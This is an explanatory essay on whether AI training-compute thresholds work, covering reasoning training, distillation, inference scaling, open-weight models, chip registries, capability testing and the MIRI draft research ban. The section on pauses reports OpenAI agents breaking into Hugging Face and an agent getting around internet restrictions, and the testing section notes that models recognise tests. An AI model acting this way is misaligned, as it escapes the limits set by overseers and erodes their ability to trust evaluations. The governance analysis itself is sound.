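Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each full generation of its GPT models with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

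| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Confidence in the estimate | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Likely | 137.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Speculative | 150.0 |

On these figures, GPT-5 took about a sixth of the compute and scored 12 points higher. It would also fall below the 10^26 threshold that American states use, so a rule based only on compute would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one. If the GPT-5 estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the rule would cover both models. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative.

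Epoch AI attributes the result to how reasoning training changed the returns on compute. In its round-number example, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would have given equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training, a saving of roughly 10× on pre-training. Epoch AI stresses that this figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

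OpenAI could have applied the same training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments and specially designed training problems, and both are slower and more expensive with a big model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI seems to have thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

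The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, and a threshold that counts only the final run leaves those experiments out.

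Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It reasoned that once reinforcement learning was no longer a small part of the compute budget, developers would have to increase total compute again to keep improving their models, and it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. If that is right, GPT-5 shows how much progress a developer can make with a new technique while staying below a threshold for a year or two, but it is weaker evidence that training compute has permanently stopped mattering.

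### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Orca, a student with 13 billion parameters, learned to imitate detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT, which had taken perhaps ten times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation can't improve the strongest existing models, because they have no better teacher.

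DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the scores. AIME and MATH are competition maths tests, and GPQA consists of very hard four-option science questions, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
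| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The process needs little data, around 4 billion tokens for R1 by Epoch AI's estimate. One pass over that many tokens with the largest student takes 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 0.02 per cent of the estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba used to pre-train the model.

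Since R1 also took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the largest student had used as much training compute as its teacher. Its scores show that distillation transfers reasoning skill with little compute, but not that it can replace pre-training. The smaller students are a better test of that, and their scores drop much more on GPQA, which requires knowledge, than on MATH.

Epoch AI estimates that the saving for broad ability is several-fold, probably less than tenfold, but its evidence is thin. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, even though the mini model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. Smaller models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

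A developer also needs access to the teacher. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Companies with the strongest models could keep them private or sell them only to selected customers. Even with good access, a student would probably need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

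### Inference scaling and Ord's argument

Unlike the other methods, inference scaling does not change the model's weights. It uses more compute on each answer. An early example is AlphaCode, a system for writing programs. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidate programs per problem outperformed a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so a thousandfold increase in inference substituted for a hundredfold increase in training compute.

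The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this undermines training thresholds. His rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by ten has the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. A tenfold increase in inference would therefore give the 5× gain in the example of the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Ord also considers a model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose inference compute is multiplied by 10,000. The rule gives a gain of 10^2.8, or about 630×, so the model would perform like one trained with somewhat less than 10^27 FLOP, even though its training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold.

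Other estimates of the exchange rate between training and inference compute agree fairly well. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For maths and coding, they think using 100,000 to a million times more reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But Pablo Villalobos co-wrote that paper, the 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, and one of the two sources behind Ord's rule, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

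Ord himself describes several limits. Many techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute gives no improvement. Getting past the plateau takes researchers' time. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might have been unable to use most of it. The plateaus were rising quickly when he wrote, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Extra inference also helps mainly with tasks that benefit from long, methodical work, especially those where a computer can check the answer. It does little for a question that a person would answer from memory.

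A more basic limit is that the extra inference uses compute for every answer, whereas the model is trained only once. Ord estimates that a model of GPT-4's size trains on about 10^13 tokens and produces about 1,000 tokens per answer. At that rate, the compute for using the model would overtake the compute for training it after 10 billion answers. With 10,000 times the inference per answer, this would happen after a million answers.

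A company's chips also limit how many people it can serve. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 10,000 times as much compute, chips that could have run a million copies can run only a hundred. Ord concludes that a model that gets its ability from inference would have a smaller immediate effect than one that gets it from training, and might even cost more than the workers it could replace.

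The shortage of chips is a real constraint on using AI to replace workers on a large scale or run millions of automated researchers. It does much less to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer. On Ord's figures, one answer at 10,000 times the normal length takes 10 million tokens, a millionth of the number used in training. A threshold meant to prevent rare, catastrophic misuse is therefore more exposed to inference scaling than one meant to slow economic change.

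Developers can also make a temporary gain from inference last by using inference during training. The model reasons at length, and the developer trains a new version to give the same answers without the long reasoning. Ord cites AlphaGo Zero as a precedent, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and DeepMind trained it to predict the results of that search. The improved program then made the next search better.

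After 40 days the cycle stopped producing gains. By then AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. So even after millions of games of training, much of its strength still depended on using extra compute for each move. Ord says it is not at all clear whether the same cycle would work for language models. Most of what people ask a language model to do has no outcome as definite as winning a game of Go.

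### How far open-weight models lag

These methods require an existing model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and further train these open-weight models.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had hardly changed.

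The true lag is probably longer. Open models may do better on public tests than on unfamiliar tasks, because their developers can train with those tests in mind. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag also rises and falls around the average. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, closed models pull ahead whenever a laboratory finds a new way to train, and open ones close the gap as other companies work out the method or distil the results.

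Some open-weight models have reached high scores with little training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It matches Grok 4, a closed xAI model trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and is within two points of GPT-5. If Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is right, part of Kimi's ability came from Claude, and the compute estimate leaves out what Anthropic used to train Claude. Either way, people can now download a model that is below the EU threshold and about as capable as the best closed models of mid-2025.

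Ord points out that if a model is only good when it uses a great deal of compute at inference, whoever downloads it has to supply that compute, so its free weights are less useful and less dangerous than those of a model whose ability came from pre-training. A user with a few important questions can supply enough compute, but a company that wants to serve millions of customers needs a data centre.

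Whether the lag stays this short also depends on what companies choose to publish. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of Chinese developers, and Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that one of them, Alibaba, was leaning towards keeping its best models closed.

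## Choosing rules to add to a compute threshold

Better algorithms, reinforcement learning, distillation and using more compute at inference all let developers improve models without a training run above a fixed threshold. One response is to keep the threshold and add other rules. The proposed rules differ in which development they would cover, how much they would cost, and how outsiders could check compliance.

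| Added rule | What it catches that a fixed threshold misses | Main cost | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the number over time | Small runs that better methods have made powerful | Covers more harmless work every year | As for any threshold, but with more sites to watch |
| Register or cap smaller clusters | Chips that could break a limit unnoticed | Burdens universities and small firms | Sales records, satellite images, inspections |
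| Test models for capability | Efficient, distilled and fine-tuned models | Many tests, with results only after training | Direct access to the model |
| Regulate the developer | Experiments, small runs and internal use | Misses newcomers and users of open-weight models | Audits, company records, reports from staff |
| Restrict research | The better methods themselves | Scientific freedom and privacy | Mostly through people, since small experiments leave little trace |

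### Lower limits and registered chips

A limit meant to keep a given capability out of reach has to fall as methods improve, and each cut reduces the number of chips needed to exceed it. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 23,000 H100s running at half speed, and reaching 10^24 takes 234. If governments set the limit at 10^24 and then cut it to a third every year, after three years nine H100s could reach it in 100 days.

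Inspectors would then have many more buildings to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and a site of that size fits in a 12-metre container.

Somebody must also have the power to change the threshold. The parties to the test ban cannot amend it until it enters into force. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold but contains no formula for them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting were dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either could block a lower limit that hurt its own companies.

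A formula fixed in advance would avoid that veto, but governments would first have to agree on a rate, and estimates of yearly progress range from 3× to 60×.

Registering chips lets governments find out who has enough of them to break a compute limit before anyone does. Scher and colleagues propose giving states 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared building. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. But a university that runs 50 chips in its basement would have to send them elsewhere and work under inspection.

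The register would work much better for new chips than for old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory. Of the 20.2 million existing AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest but that about a million might stay unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they add that intelligence agencies may see more than open researchers do.

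A cheaper approach relies on cloud companies, which already record how much computing power each customer uses. Barnett suggests that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent instead. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This count would include failed experiments, which the EU's training total leaves out. But each provider sees only its own customers' usage, and the largest developers own many of their chips.

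Caps on cluster size will also become less reliable if developers get better at spreading a large run over several smaller clusters.

### Testing capability whatever the compute

A capability test measures the abilities that worry legislators, so it can catch a model that needed little compute. A compute threshold alone would miss Kimi K2.5, for example. Britain already uses capability tests to some extent. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, rather than because the models crossed a compute threshold. According to Ansari, this avoids relying on a threshold that may become outdated, but it depends on companies continuing to volunteer.

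A mandatory version would need a way to choose which models to test, since people publish far more fine-tuned models than any agency could examine. It would also have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. A model's score can rise if someone gives it better instructions, tools, more inference compute or a little fine-tuning, so a low score on a quick test is poor evidence of what a determined user could get from the model.

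Even careful testing can only show that a model can do something. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on an AI model's capabilities, and that newer models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results harder to trust. Barnett points out that researchers also have trouble translating a test score into a level of risk. A rule that forbids releasing a model after a bad result is therefore easier to defend than one that treats a good result as proof of safety.

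Testing models only after training is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. Developers may use 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but they can run it on a few. Training a large model involves making many copies of its weights, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to another state that all of them have been deleted. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a test first reveals the danger after training, a government can still stop the company from selling the model, but it can't return to the situation before the model existed.

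Testing partly finished models would give earlier warning. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body request saved versions of a model during training and order a pause if they showed worrying abilities. Testing them would help most when capabilities improve gradually, and less when the improvement comes from the final stage of post-training.

### Regulating the developer

A law can also impose duties on a company that apply to all its AI work. If such a law covered every company that had ever trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have come under it by training GPT-4.5. The law would then have covered GPT-5 too, even if OpenAI trained it with less compute than that, as Epoch AI estimates. It could also cover experiments, distilled models and systems that the company uses only internally.

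The American state laws only partly solve the problem of companies staying under a compute threshold. In Illinois, even a company with high revenue must exceed 10^26 FLOP before the law applies, so one that got equally strong results with 9 × 10^25 would be exempt. A test based on a company's AI research spending, or the number of chips it controls, would be harder to avoid, because a company can reduce the compute in one training run more easily than it can reduce its overall size.

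The weakness of this approach is its focus on large organisations. A revenue test would miss a new company with a strong model and few customers, as well as someone who downloads an open-weight model and improves it. Regulators would still need a rule about models to cover them.

Checking compliance is easier than for most of the other options because governments already audit companies. Barnett would require developers to report safety incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' capabilities, and would protect employees who reveal problems. He also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at the companies. The American nuclear regulator has had such inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, according to Scher.

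Scher also considers a lighter measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden work. This resembles the US requirement that chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. The measure costs little and would deter a careless company, though probably not a state-backed one. Developer rules are a strong addition to domestic law but a weaker basis for a treaty, because a government can order its own companies to admit auditors but must persuade a rival to do the same.

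### Stopping kinds of training

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some of their work, defining the pauses by the kind of work rather than by total FLOP. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced in August, in reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

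Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. The company had also halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

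The companies were responding to what their agents could do and access, which can't be determined from the size of a training run. A FLOP limit would not have singled out this work, because reinforcement learning can use much less compute than pre-training, and OpenAI's September pause included inference, which is not covered by training thresholds.

These pauses would be hard to write into law. A company can decide for itself which environments are "higher-risk" and change its mind later, but a court would need a definition. Inspectors would also have to read the training code and check which tools the model could use, because two runs with the same compute can look identical from outside. The test-ban negotiators faced a similar difficulty when they considered banning work by its purpose. The pauses are good evidence that developers can stop one kind of training without shutting down everything,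 but they were short, and the companies chose their terms.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine several of these rules with restrictions on research in a draft agreement published for MIRI in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks) because they believe that building it with anything like present methods could lead to human extinction. The draft would let people keep using existing models. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

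The draft's monitored band runs from 10^22 FLOP to 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. The draft sets the lower limit where it does so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

The band is also meant to detect progress. The technical body could test models from these runs to measure how much capability a given amount of compute produced. If capability at the same compute rose from one year to the next, better methods would be spreading despite the research restrictions, and the body could lower the limits. Governments that have signed the test ban receive no comparable regular measure of how much other states' laboratories learn from subcritical experiments and simulation.

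Runs in the band could use only methods on an approved list, or whitelist. Inspectors would read the code, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. The rule would make it harder for a secret group to test a discovery on a large, registered cluster. It would not reveal discoveries that stayed on small or undeclared machines, and the list does not cover methods such as prompting, which improve a model's answers without changing its weights.

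### What research the draft would restrict

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for adding other rules to a compute threshold. Steady improvement in algorithms would force governments to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. A sudden advance could do the same with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods.

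The draft therefore covers:

- new training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need;
- methods that would let developers avoid monitoring;
- better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them.

A research division within the technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research for specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

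That boundary would be hard to apply. A team that improves the way it filters medical texts may find a technique that works on any text, and better data has been a major source of progress. Because the draft uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically", the research division would have to decide how large an improvement must be to count. India's proposal to ban the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons had a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues at least provide for an institution to interpret the words, and the test ban's preamble never had one.

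### How far the nuclear precedents go

Limits on activity have fairly close precedents. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, an example of states fitting a treaty to what they could verify. The 1991 START treaty required Washington and Moscow to declare where their strategic weapons were, admit inspectors, and share almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. International nuclear inspectors already run more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, so constant monitoring of a data centre would not be entirely new.

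For research, the draft relies on the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech, and that question is still open.

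The paper also cites a centre founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapon scientists peaceful work. It is a useful model for helping researchers who would lose their jobs under the agreement.

Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows states can adopt a measure, not that it will work for AI. The 1946 act is a weak precedent even for adoption, because it restricted who could learn about nuclear weapons while American laboratories went on improving them. An AI research ban would have to stop the best-informed people from working on the subject, including those employed by governments.

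### Verifying a research ban

In his 2026 study, Scher listed 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of registered chips, and three at keeping dangerous methods and models from spreading. He notes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, encouraging leaders to condemn violations might prevent some but would not reveal any.

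Scher starts from Barnett's finding that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Scher calls such clusters "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. He did not study detection fully, but his judgement fits the evidence on data centres, where analysts using satellite images already struggle with sites a hundred times larger.

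Verification would therefore depend heavily on people. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six leading developers, then raised the figure to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish less. They think a few hundred of these people may be critical. A broader count would include about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, and including anyone with basic technical knowledge would bring the total to millions. Interviews are practical for the first group but not for millions of people.

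Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to informants and their families. He is less confident about lie detector tests. The CIA requires its staff to take them, but scientists have not established that they screen people reliably.

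For declared organisations, he favours software that checks all research code and reports only suspected violations, so inspectors would not see the rest. This requires proof that all code goes through the check and that nobody can get forbidden work past it. Researchers could also register their plans in advance and submit results before publishing them. Registration would prevent some accidental breaches, but nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to.

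A ban could still slow progress without catching every experiment. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and a secret group would need more chips to find out which ones scale. Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If a few methods account for most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the ban's effect would depend on whether the remaining researchers could find and test one of them.

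Automated research would make verification harder, because a secret project would have few human experts who might reveal it. It would need only chips and a capable model, which is easy to copy. But Scher notes that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than surveillance of people. Overall, he remains uncertain how well governments could verify a ban.

### Objections to restricting research

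Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Scientists usually learn from open publication, and a ban on teaching or sharing a method would affect people who don't want to build a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues hope the harm outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within it. The restrictions could also hinder safety research, because a method for understanding a model may show how to improve it.

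Monitoring would be intrusive even if the rules were narrow. Governments would interview some researchers and track where they work, and inspectors might oversee software on their work computers. Checking whether people used AI models for forbidden research could mean scanning ordinary users' requests. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

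The MIRI authors reply that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Someone who shares their view of the danger has a reason to accept some surveillance, but this argument does little to protect a researcher whose government abuses the system. The authors propose international control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards, and all three depend on the cooperation of the governments that would hold the information.

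The practical objections are at least as strong. States may refuse to open military data centres and classified research programmes to inspectors, and Barnett points out that refusing would cause suspicion even if they had nothing to hide. The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, but the United States and China would both have to agree to each one, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. As a last resort, states could use cyberattacks or military force against a project that broke the rules, which makes a mistaken accusation very dangerous.

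The technology is also unfinished. Ansari reports an estimate that chips able to enforce such rules would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, or the chips would have to stay off. Ansari's account is useful because the draft and the studies by Scher and Barnett all come from MIRI, which wants a halt. Their agreement that research restrictions are needed is therefore not independent confirmation.

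Barnett recommends that governments begin with measures that would be useful even if they never ban research. They could track AI chips, require developers to report what their models can do, pay for better monitoring technology and start exchanging information with rivals. These steps are much less burdensome than a research ban, and some, such as tracking chips, become harder the longer governments wait. They would give a government a better chance of learning what a company had done with a better algorithm, though they would not stop the company from finding one.
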